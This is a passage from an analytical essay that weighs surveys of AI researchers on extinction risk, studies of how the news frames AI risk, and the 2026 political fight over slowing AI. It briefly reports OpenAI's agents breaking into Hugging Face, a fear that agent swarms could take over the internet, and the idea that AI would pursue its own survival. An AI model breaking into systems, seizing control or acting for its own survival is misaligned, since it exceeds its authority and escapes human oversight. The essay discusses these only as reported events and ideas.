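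The 3% for extinction also seems less like evidence of dismissal when compared with the other small categories in UCL's table. Bias was the top worry of 4.5% of respondents, privacy of 4.0% and environmental harm of 1.3%. With answers spread across 51 categories, almost any particular worry will get a small percentage, so a low figure doesn't prove that AI researchers don't take that worry seriously.

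The result also depends on how the team drew the categories. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Because some answers went into more than one category, the three together cover between 4.0% and 8.4% of answers. Not all of these respondents had a catastrophe in mind. One worried about using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it shares our interests. Even at 8.4%, worries about AI escaping control would be far less common than worries about malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, which appeared in nearly 25% of answers.

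The survey is therefore good evidence that most researchers don't put extinction first, but it can't show that they think extinction is unlikely, because it had no question about likelihood. Karanam answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not", which goes further than the data allow. Karanam, who did most of the coding, is more careful in the article itself, where she says that the 3% doesn't tell the full story and that a larger group worried about control or alignment.

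Both surveys also found that researchers are mostly optimistic. In UCL's survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. A researcher who expects AI to go well, worries mainly about misuse and doesn't rule out extinction fits none of the camps in the public debate.

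### Dietterich's objection

Grace's team also invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, who read the questions and declined. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that people will eventually build machines that outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He would rather fund careful research on each risk than collect guesses. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey included no explanation of how AI would cause extinction.

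Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. As for her own bias, she said she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct.

Dietterich is right about one question, which asked respondents to assume that such machines will exist and to say how good or bad the long-run effect would be. The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5%. But the three versions of the extinction question didn't include that assumption, and their medians were 5% or 10%, so the assumption can't explain why researchers gave such high numbers.

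His complaint about guesswork is harder to answer. People asked for a percentage will give one even if they have never thought about the question. Extinction through losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, yet respondents asked about the first gave a higher median than those asked about the second. Some of that gap may be chance, because different people answered each version. The forecasts of when AI will match human abilities contain a larger inconsistency. Respondents gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put the same odds on machines being able to do every job only in 2116.

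Grace and colleagues also cite a study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates who first saw the odds of some rare events gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower than those who did not. If AI researchers reacted the same way, a median estimate of 5% could fall to a few millionths of a percent.

Grace, defending the survey's methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, doubts that respondents would enter 5% if they meant a negligible risk. Somebody who meant one in a million would enter 0 or 1, and many respondents gave figures well above 5. People who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or slightly higher numbers than those who hadn't. These are good reasons to think respondents meant what they wrote, but they may still have had little basis for their numbers. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting.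 The 5% is best read as evidence that AI researchers don't dismiss the danger, and is much weaker evidence of how large the danger is.

### Who answered, and who didn't

Both surveys could suffer from non-response bias, which arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. The risk looks greater for the UCL survey. The team invited 99,516 people and reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 finished, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the people invited. The best-known result, about respondents' greatest worry, is based on answers from less than 4% of those invited.

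Suppose 6,600 of 100,000 researchers worry most about existential risk, and they are half as likely as the others to answer a survey from a department of science and technology studies. If 2% of them and 4% of the others reply, 132 of the 3,868 answers will name existential risk. The survey result will be 3.4%, although the true figure is 6.6%. If they were instead twice as likely as the others to reply, the same 3.4% result would mean a true figure of only 1.7%, so they would be a small minority in either case.

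The same test is more damaging to the claim, based on AI Impacts' 2023 survey, that most researchers see at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes. In that survey, 58% of respondents held this view. If people who hold it were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share would be 41%, a large minority rather than a majority.

Grace's FAQ compares the two surveys, and O'Donovan and colleagues cite it as an interesting response to the methods of both. AI Impacts offered participants $50, sent many reminders and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so that people couldn't easily base their decision to reply on their views about risk. It also looked up details of people who hadn't replied. Women, for example, were less likely to take part and tended to expect less extreme outcomes. UCL offered no payment. Grace adds that the UCL team reported no attempt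 to measure non-response bias and left out a fifth of the completed surveys. Grace also complains that the team's choice of population was not transparent. This no longer seems fair, because the 2026 paper explains that the team drew names at random from researchers with papers in four AI categories on a preprint site.

Her strongest evidence is that AI Impacts respondents who said they had thought a little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample. So although enthusiasts for AI safety may well have been keener to reply, they can't have produced the median. This doesn't account for people like Dietterich, who refuse to take part because they dislike the questions. Grace thinks there are few of them, but the evidence is thin. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who hadn't taken part a way to say why, and only twelve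 did.

A survey with no protection against self-selection can produce very unrepresentative results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of AI Impacts' question to the audience at a talk at Harvard. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. The wording was slightly different and more than two years had passed since AI Impacts' survey, but the median was probably this high mainly because people who go to a talk about extinction by AI are unusually worried about it. Self-selection can also work in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys of AI researchers may attract those most optimistic about the field's potential.

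Each team also has a point of view. Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for AI Impacts' survey. Stilgoe has publicly argued that talk of extinction distracts regulators, and the UCL paper criticises AI safety for putting speculative risks ahead of more immediate ones. Each team chose a question whose answer was likely to suit its outlook. That is a form of steering, but there is no sign that either team distorted its results. Grace and colleagues reported that misinformation worried their respondents most, and O'Donovan and colleagues published the figure for alignment and control that weakens their headline finding.

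### Why some experts worry less

To find out why experts disagree so much, Field asked 111 people, most of them academics, how well they knew four terms from safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would also pursue certain others, such as its own survival. Nearly two thirds had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew the terms less well tended to worry less. For example, 41% of those less familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than people) thought we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15% of those who knew the term.

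Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. If so, the prominent people who warn about AI risk may know research that their colleagues haven't yet read, and opinion should move towards their view as more researchers read it.

But the relationship could also run the other way. People who fear an AI catastrophe have more reason to read about it and learn the vocabulary than people who find the idea far-fetched. Similarly, most people who know the technical terms of astrology believe in it, but not because learning the terms reveals that it is true.

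Field's data only weakly support the idea that ignorance explains the disagreement, though they don't settle which of these readings is right. The strongest correlation between knowing a term and rejecting the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Familiarity had almost no relationship with whether people thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field also gave each participant a short text, either a warning about advanced AI or an ordinary news article, and views barely changed in either group. This is a weak test because a few pages can't teach anyone a whole subject, but people who doubted the danger only because they had never encountered the arguments might have been expected to change their minds a little.

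Another difficulty is that the sample included about ten safety researchers, most of them from the same Cambridge fellowship that supported Field's study. They knew the terms well and strongly disagreed that the risks are overstated. A small group at one extreme can create much of a weak correlation, so it would help to see the figures without them.

Labels like "sceptic" also oversimplify researchers' views. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These add up to 120%, so about a fifth of respondents or more must have agreed with both statements.

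### Risk specialists, and the question of politics

The study by Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. After three rounds, the panel gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carry on as they are.

A catastrophe in this study could be much less severe than extinction. More than a million deaths would qualify, but so would more than $100 billion in financial losses. A market crash caused by a faulty AI system would count if it cost investors $150 billion, even if nobody died. The panel's figures therefore aren't directly comparable to the 5% from AI Impacts.

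The panel also wasn't meant to represent AI researchers. Its members qualified through their work on AI risk or governance, and some put themselves forward through a public form. Each estimated probabilities only for risks they knew about. Saeri and colleagues warn that such people may be systematically more worried than other experts. But the panel didn't agree on what to worry about most. When its members picked their three greatest concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 27%, followed by the centralisation of power and disinformation.

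The survey by Bao and colleagues comes closest to testing whether politics shapes researchers' views, because it measured political ideology as well as opinions about AI. Scientists were about twice as likely as the public to see both high risks and high benefits in AI (41% against 21%), and much less likely to be sceptical of the technology (9.5% against 25%). O'Donovan and colleagues, who summarise the study, don't report how these views relate to ideology, so the figures neither support nor undermine the charge that researchers' warnings are political.

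Three quarters of respondents to the AAAI survey doubted that scaling up current methods would lead to general intelligence, which separates them from people at the leading companies who expect superhuman systems within a few years. A researcher can think that general intelligence needs a new idea and still fear what happens when someone has it, though the survey is sometimes used as an argument against the warnings. In the same survey, 77% said they would prioritize designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing general intelligence directly.

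### What open letters can show

Before most of these surveys, the main evidence that experts were worried was the list of people who signed a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. The statement called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", along with threats like pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included more than 100 professors of AI, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and the musician Grimes also signed.

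The statement showed that concern about extinction extended beyond a few eccentrics. That was part of its purpose, since the accompanying text said that people found it hard to speak up about extreme risks. But a list of signatures can't show what share of a profession agrees, because it doesn't count people who refused to sign or never heard of it.

A short, general statement attracts more names than a precise one would, but makes it harder to tell what each signatory believes. This one gives no probability or date, so someone who puts the risk at 0.5% could sign it beside someone who puts it at 50%. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed, but wrote on his blog a few days later that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He thought AI was a danger to take seriously, like pandemics and nuclear war, but not one to panic about.

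Letters from company employees are better evidence of sincerity, because the people who sign them may be risking their careers. The petition on slowing AI development that 394 OpenAI employees signed shows that more than a handful of staff share the fears of people like Coxon and Irving, but it gives only a minimum for how many do. If 4,000 people could have signed, about a tenth did. The rest would include people who disagreed, people who agreed but feared for their jobs, and people who never sign petitions.

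### The people the surveys miss

Coxon's claim about the people building AI referred to the staff of the leading companies. The surveys provide little evidence about this group. About 77% of UCL's respondents worked at universities or research organisations. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts' 2024 sample probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences used to find people to survey.

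The surveys don't suggest that researchers in industry are unusually worried about AI. Researchers at companies were more likely than others to tell the UCL team that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and Karanam says that the share most worried about extinction was about the same in companies and universities. In Field's survey, the 18 people from industry were slightly more likely than the academics to call catastrophic risks overstated. But "industry" includes engineers who maintain a bank's fraud detector as well as those who train new models at Anthropic. An anonymous survey of a random sample of staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would be a much better test of what Coxon said.

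The best-known voices on both sides hold more extreme views than researchers in general. Irving's 50% is higher than the estimates of at least three quarters of respondents to AI Impacts' latest survey. Hubinger's figure looks more typical, since half of the respondents also gave 10% or more, but he was speaking of all humans dying within ten years. The survey question also covered lasting disempowerment, and most versions of it had no deadline. LeCun's complete lack of concern is unusual too, because most respondents in 2023 gave at least a 5% chance of something as bad as extinction.

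Opinion may have changed since these surveys, which all took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and before AI solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. The publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in the first days of October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30% thought it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible. Nearly half still expected AI's long-term effect to be good.

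Almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. In 2023, when AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower one and 39% a faster one. Together, these results are only weak evidence of a shift towards caution, because the questions were different and the newer poll's sample of 103 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points even if it is perfectly random. AI Impacts has kept its main questions almost unchanged since 2016, so another round of its survey would show much more reliably whether the events of 2026 have moved researchers' views closer to those of the people who issue warnings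 in their name.

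## How the news frames AI risk

Most people learn about AI's dangers from the news, not from surveys of AI researchers. A news story can give a one-sided impression even if everything in it is true, because of framing, which is the choice of which aspect of a subject to emphasize.

When a hospital buys a program for reading X-rays, two reporters may write different stories about it that are both accurate. A business reporter learns of the purchase from the maker's press release, interviews the chief executive, and writes a story headlined "AI cuts waiting times". A health reporter learns from a nurse that the program missed several fractures, interviews a radiologist, and writes "AI misses broken bones". The stories differ because the reporters treated different events as news, quoted different people and stressed different things in the headline.

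*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) describes "framing contests", in which professionals, users and journalists each promote the frame they prefer for AI. The study draws on millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, and on interviews with 57 AI professionals. One of the main contests is over whether to slow down or speed up AI development. *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026) sorts frames into four categories: conceptualization, newness, user experience and evaluation. Most studies of AI news focus on evaluation, meaning whether a story presents AI as good or bad.

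### Industry as the source of the news

In 2018 the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice the share that relied on academics and six times the share that relied on government. Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem a company wanted to solve.

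"Dominated" is a little strong, since the factsheet itself, *An industry-led debate*, describes industry as the largest group of sources, not the majority. Its lead author, J. Scott Brennen, pointed out that news organisations had been cutting specialist science and technology reporting. A general reporter with an hour to file can use a press release much faster than a technical paper, so reporters could rely on industry sources without having any sympathy for the industry.

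*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reviews other research from before ChatGPT and reports similar findings, with most studies judging coverage positive overall. One study of 30 years of American and British news found that the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space and that journalists favoured industry experts over academics.

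### What changed after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842.

The researchers used software that identifies what kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning with a speaker and a topic. Between the two periods, the share of warnings roughly tripled, and the share of articles that referred at least once to danger or a related subject, such as crime or deception, rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The researchers also read 400 of these sentences, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones. Much of the increase came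 from mentions of specific abuses, such as fraud. Vague references to AI's dangers also roughly doubled, to nearly 30% of the sentences.

Ryazanov and colleagues call the later coverage "much more alarmist", but their data don't quite show this. The second period included the open letter calling for a pause in AI training and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google. An article that calmly reports Hinton's warnings about AI still adds to the count of warnings. Chatbots had also given cheats and fraudsters a new tool, so some of the new danger was real. The sample also leaves out subscription newspapers such as The New York Times.

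*Less hype, more drama*, a University of Manchester study, examined coverage in The New York Times, a Dutch newspaper and a Brazilian newspaper from June 2020 to September 2023. It reports that these papers were more critical of AI than people had assumed.

### Whether North American newspapers are especially worried about AI

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, tried to find out whether American and Canadian journalists write gloomily about AI because AI worries them or because they write gloomily about most things. They searched 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East for articles that mentioned AI between January 2022 and September 2024. A language model listed three central topics for each article, and they kept the 8,924 articles where AI was one of them. For comparison, they added 4,000 of the rejected articles, 1,000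 from each region, for a total of 12,924.

Piper and Pearman then had two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, state the moral of every article in one sentence, as if the article were a fable, and reduce that sentence to a few keywords. For example, a story about a chatbot that leaked medical records might have the moral "Companies should protect people's data before they chase profits" and the keywords "privacy" and "responsibility". The models also rated the tone of each story as positive, neutral or negative. To reduce the influence of the instructions' wording, Piper and Pearman wrote eight versions and picked one at random for each article.

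People checked the keywords for 100 of the articles without knowing which model had produced them. They rated 96% of GPT-4o's keywords and 82% of Gemini's at least moderately relevant. Piper and Pearman report no such check of the tone ratings, on which their main conclusion depends.

A moral counted as cautionary if its keywords included any of 13 words, such as "risk", "safety", "ethics" or "trust". North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral than articles from the other regions. The predicted share of negative stories was also higher in North America, at 33.1%, compared with between 12.8% and 14.7% in the other regions.

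But North American news was even more negative in the comparison articles, at 40.8%, against 14.9% to 24.5% elsewhere. The gap with other regions was 18 to 20 points on AI and 16 to 26 points on other subjects. North American stories about AI were therefore less negative than the region's other stories, and the gap with other regions was not clearly larger for AI. This is not the pattern one would expect if North American journalists were unusually alarmed by AI.

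Piper and Pearman also compared the morals of stories with the same tone, which reduced the regional gap from 15.1 points to 5.0. Tone alone can produce such a gap. If 80% of negative stories and 40% of all others had a cautionary moral in every region, a region where 33% of stories were negative would have cautionary morals in 53% of its stories, and a region where 13% were negative would have them in 45%. The two regions would differ by 8 points even though their journalists drew the same lessons from equally negative stories. The actual remaining gap of 5 points comes mostly from India and China, because the difference from Middle Eastern outlets almost disappeared. The gap also remained when they left out each newspaper in turn.

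The fall to 5 points is weaker evidence than the comparison with other subjects. In their published instructions, Piper and Pearman asked the models how each story portrays AI, not how negative the story is overall. A journalist alarmed by AI will portray it negatively, so adjusting for that portrayal may remove some of the alarm Piper and Pearman were looking for.

The comparison with other subjects has a similar flaw. Its articles came from the same search for "AI", and the models rated how AI was portrayed in articles that were mainly about something else. Rating the overall tone of ordinary crime, health and trade stories would better show how a newspaper usually covers the news. The results still count against the idea that North American newspapers cover AI with special alarm, but they don't rule it out. They also can't show how newspapers reacted to later events, such as the break-in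 at Hugging Face in July 2026.

A 2025 comparison of 12 countries by Muhammad Ittefaq and colleagues, which Piper and Pearman cite, also found that coverage was more negative in North America than in other regions. North American readers who conclude from their newspapers that the world is worried about AI may be generalising from regional coverage.

### Chinese state media

State control gives Chinese media a different slant. In *Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?*, Zeng, Chang and Schäfer (2020) analysed 140,000 articles published from 2015 to 2018 on the Communist Party's People's Daily Online and the social media platform WeChat. Both sources were strongly positive, gave most attention to AI's economic potential and contained little critical debate, although the researchers had expected WeChat users to challenge the official view. Government agencies and technology companies dominated both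 sources.

China's 2017 AI plan is direct evidence that the government wanted such coverage. A passage about guiding public opinion, quoted in *On the use of pride, hope and fear* (van Noort, 2022), calls for traditional and new media to inform the public of "healthy developments in AI".

Chinese state media do cover risk, though. Van Noort studied English-language videos from the state's international broadcaster, CGTN, and found that they expressed pride and hope but also discussed job losses and data privacy.

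China's leaders have since spoken more openly about the danger. Xi Jinping referred explicitly to "loss of control" in a speech at the World AI Conference, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. But official media still praise the government's record. The front page of the *People's Daily* on 17 August 2026 carried one column on how China's AI policies benefit its own people and another on how they benefit the rest of the world, according to the China Media Project.

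### Negative coverage is mostly not about extinction

Piper and Pearman's figures can't support the complaint that the press is full of doom. Their list of cautionary words includes "risk" and "safety", which might refer to extinction, but also "fairness", "privacy" and "transparency", which usually concern harms that AI does now. People who make this complaint often treat any negative story about AI as a story about extinction.

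Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, counted existential risk separately. They collected 42,853 articles from 27 countries, published in English between January 2022 and October 2024, and used GPT-4o to find and classify the harms they mentioned. It found harms in 16,312 articles, and an article could mention several kinds:

| Kind of risk | Share of the articles that mention harm |
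|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse images | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

About 1,180 articles, less than 3% of those the team collected, mentioned existential risk. The ranking of risks by number of mentions also roughly matches what AI researchers told the UCL team they worried about most. Still, the AI ethics community could point out that extinction was mentioned almost four times as often as environmental damage.

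These percentages are approximate. GPT-4o found at least 70% of the cases human readers put in each of these categories, but for some categories the readers disagreed with more than a third of the labels it assigned. The team could download only about a quarter of the articles it wanted, mainly because of paywalls and dead links. Counting articles also ignores their prominence. A front-page interview with someone who expects humanity to die and a short item about a faulty chatbot each count once, though far more people will remember the interview.

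### Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets

The 2018 British study found that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones stressed ethical questions such as discrimination and privacy. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found a less predictable pattern in 7,893 American articles on AI's harms. It used a fact-checking website's ratings of each outlet's politics.

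| Kind of risk | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious use and misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning outlets wrote about discrimination more often than left-leaning ones, but they meant something different by it. Their examples included Google's Gemini drawing America's founders as people of colour and chatbots that favour the left. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and on a pregnant woman arrested after face recognition wrongly identified her as a carjacking suspect. The outlets also differed on misuse. Right-leaning ones feared that the government would use AI to suppress conservative opinions, while left-leaning ones feared that AI would spread far-right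 propaganda.

In the 27-country study, 9.1% of right-leaning outlets' articles mentioned existential risk, compared with 6.8% of left-leaning outlets' articles, which is not the divide that the politics of regulation might suggest. When American outlets wrote about failures of AI systems, those on the right focused on loss of control and the end of humanity, while those on the left focused on unreliable products and weak safeguards. Much of the right-leaning press was evidently not following the accelerationists around Trump, who dismiss fears of extinction.

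These differences rest on few articles, because strongly right-leaning outlets supplied only about 460, or roughly 6% of the American sample. The two studies also used the same news database for the same period, so neither independently confirms the other. In the global data, outlets at both ends of the spectrum reported more on AI's risks than those in the centre, which suggests that partisan outlets on both sides find it useful to report on AI's dangers.

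### Alarm, industry and the choice of topic

More recent counts also find that tone depends on where journalists work and whom they quote. Carma, a commercial media-monitoring company, analysed 12,000 articles published by 500 outlets during 2025 and rated 57% of the coverage positive, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*. Chief executives were the most visible commentators and the most consistently positive. Carma may define a positive story differently from academics, so its figures deserve some caution, but they suggest that industry still has the sourcing advantage it had in Britain in 2018.

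Leading American newspapers are more guarded. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three prominent US dailies, describes their tone as cautious and finds that they pay more attention to everyday uses and current effects than to speculative futures. Stories were more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. The choice of source may explain this, but a story that quotes only the vendor is often a product announcement, which would probably be positive anyway.

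In Piper and Pearman's sample of North American articles, AI got its worst coverage in stories about politics, and also got bad coverage in those about law, entertainment and the media. Stories about healthcare, computer chips, retail and finance were more favourable. Journalists have their own interests too, because AI threatens their jobs, and The New York Times, one of the newspapers in the sample, sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023. Newspapers deserve the same suspicion as companies and donors, though these interests don't make their criticism wrong.

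The press therefore has no single bias about AI. It leans towards industry sources. Its tone is fairly positive worldwide and more cautious in North America, where the concerns are mostly about politics, work and rights rather than extinction. These counts all cover periods before September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation put extinction in the headlines, so the balance may have shifted since.

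Alarm and deference to industry can also occur in the same story. If an article quotes only Sam Altman, and he says AI might end humanity, researchers who count sources will class it as industry-led, and researchers who measure tone will class it as negative. Gary Marcus could cite it as an example of doom-mongering that enriches AI companies, and Emily Bender could cite it as an example of reporting that believes insiders and ignores their critics.

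## Political and paid campaigns over AI risk

Some people spend money to change what the public hears about AI risk. In 2018, Seth Baum published a paper on how doubts about superintelligence could serve political ends. He found no advertising campaigns by sceptics and few personal attacks. One sceptic had apologised for quoting a comparison of the philosopher Nick Bostrom with Donald Trump. By 2026, both sides were spending tens of millions of dollars, and personal attacks had become routine.

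### What Baum expected

Baum contrasts politicized skepticism with intellectual skepticism, which aims at better understanding and is essential to research. The same remark can be both. For example, when Mark Zuckerberg played down fears of superintelligence, he may have both believed what he said and hoped to keep regulators away from Facebook.

Baum's main precedent is the "tobacco strategy". From the 1950s, cigarette makers told officials and the public that the science on smoking and cancer was unresolved and that governments therefore had no grounds to regulate. Companies and ideological opponents of regulation later made the same argument about acid rain, global warming and industrial chemicals. Such a campaign can succeed just by keeping the argument going, without winning it or convincing scientists.

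Baum thought AI companies might do this if regulation threatened large profits. That condition now holds, though in 2018 it was unclear how profitable general-purpose AI would be. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale in September 2026 that could value it at $2 trillion. States had also begun to regulate advanced AI, as New York did with its RAISE Act.

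Ideology also motivated earlier campaigns, because the people behind them often opposed regulation on principle. Baum cited a survey of 600 technology entrepreneurs, most of whom held liberal views but disliked government regulation. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz share that dislike. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks for regulation, so the AI industry is not united against it as the tobacco industry was.

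Baum also gave reasons why doubt about superintelligence would be hard to dispel. Nobody can test a system that doesn't exist, which is still true of superintelligence, although misbehaving agents now provide some evidence about weaker systems. He expected some of the people who build AI to be persuasive doubters for years, since builders know the technology best and have the most to lose from restrictions. Some builders are doubters, but others now make many of the most alarming statements. He also noted that companies such as Facebook, unlike cigarette makers, could sway opinion through their own platforms. Much of the argument in September 2026 took place on X, whose owner, Elon Musk, sided with the people asking for a slowdown.

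Baum also wrote in his paper that AI companies might express concern about superintelligence, rather than skepticism, to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their care for the environment. He took no side on whether the danger is real, and he allowed that politicized skepticism could do good if it prevented a harmful regulation.

### September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September, about four months after joining. His post on X accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" had more than 110 million views within days. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him and added that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Many people took Hubinger's post as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing before the share sale. Axios points out that Geoffrey Hinton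 and others had been giving similar odds for years.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to slow down. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", which Outlook India's *Why AI's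 Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reasonably does not treat as support for the whole plan.

Trump replied on Sunday that calls to regulate AI were "treasonous", and on Monday he posted about AI six times. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" and himself "the Hoax Buster" (RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'*, 2026). In another post he compared the warnings to those about climate change and said that the people behind them would turn out to be working against American interests (Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’*). On Tuesday the speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, explained that the hoax was the claim that everyone will be dead in ten years (Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*). Johnson's statement is much narrower than Trump's, and even Hubinger could accept it, since a risk somewhat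 above 10% still makes survival more likely than not.

Trump's posts go further than the tobacco strategy of calling the science unresolved. He said there was nothing to resolve, and he gave no argument about what AI can or can't do. He did say that he wanted economic growth from AI and data centres. According to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, his financial disclosures also show that he spent millions of dollars on shares in companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet. He may still believe everything he posted.

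China rejected Amodei's plan for the opposite reason. Its state-run *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Alberto quotes the passage in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. American policy then moved closer to the plan than Trump's posts suggest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) credits the White House with setting up a hotline to China for AI incidents, and with an accord that recommends industry-wide steps similar to the evaluators in his plan.

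The pollster David Shor found that the importance voters attach to AI rose as much in one week of September as in the whole previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues, about level with crime, according to posts collected by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who shares the AI safety community's fears. In Shor's polling, 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and 80% expected widespread job losses. Evidently, some voters who think AI may threaten humanity still care more about other issues.

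On 24 September the news site Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had been working with Coxon. It cited two sources who knew of the arrangement and an email from 9 September in which the firm tried to book him for an interview. That same day, a Fox News host asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on his whistleblowing, and he answered "Not at all". If Pirate Wires is right, that answer was misleading. Coxon also told The Washington Post that no organisation had helped him promote the announcement before he posted it. The email doesn't contradict this, because it was sent the day after the post. He acknowledged that about ten people in a group chat had helped to spread the post.

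RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) adds that Coxon had no money at stake in Anthropic because he left before his shares vested. But leaving early meant giving up those shares, so he had a financial incentive to stay. He also still owns equity in OpenAI, which a slowdown could make less valuable. Having a publicist affects how many people hear a warning but has no bearing on whether it is true. DEY. represents Eliezer Yudkowsky, but its clients have also included Timnit Gebru, one of the best-known critics of the AI safety community, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*.

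### Money in the 2026 elections

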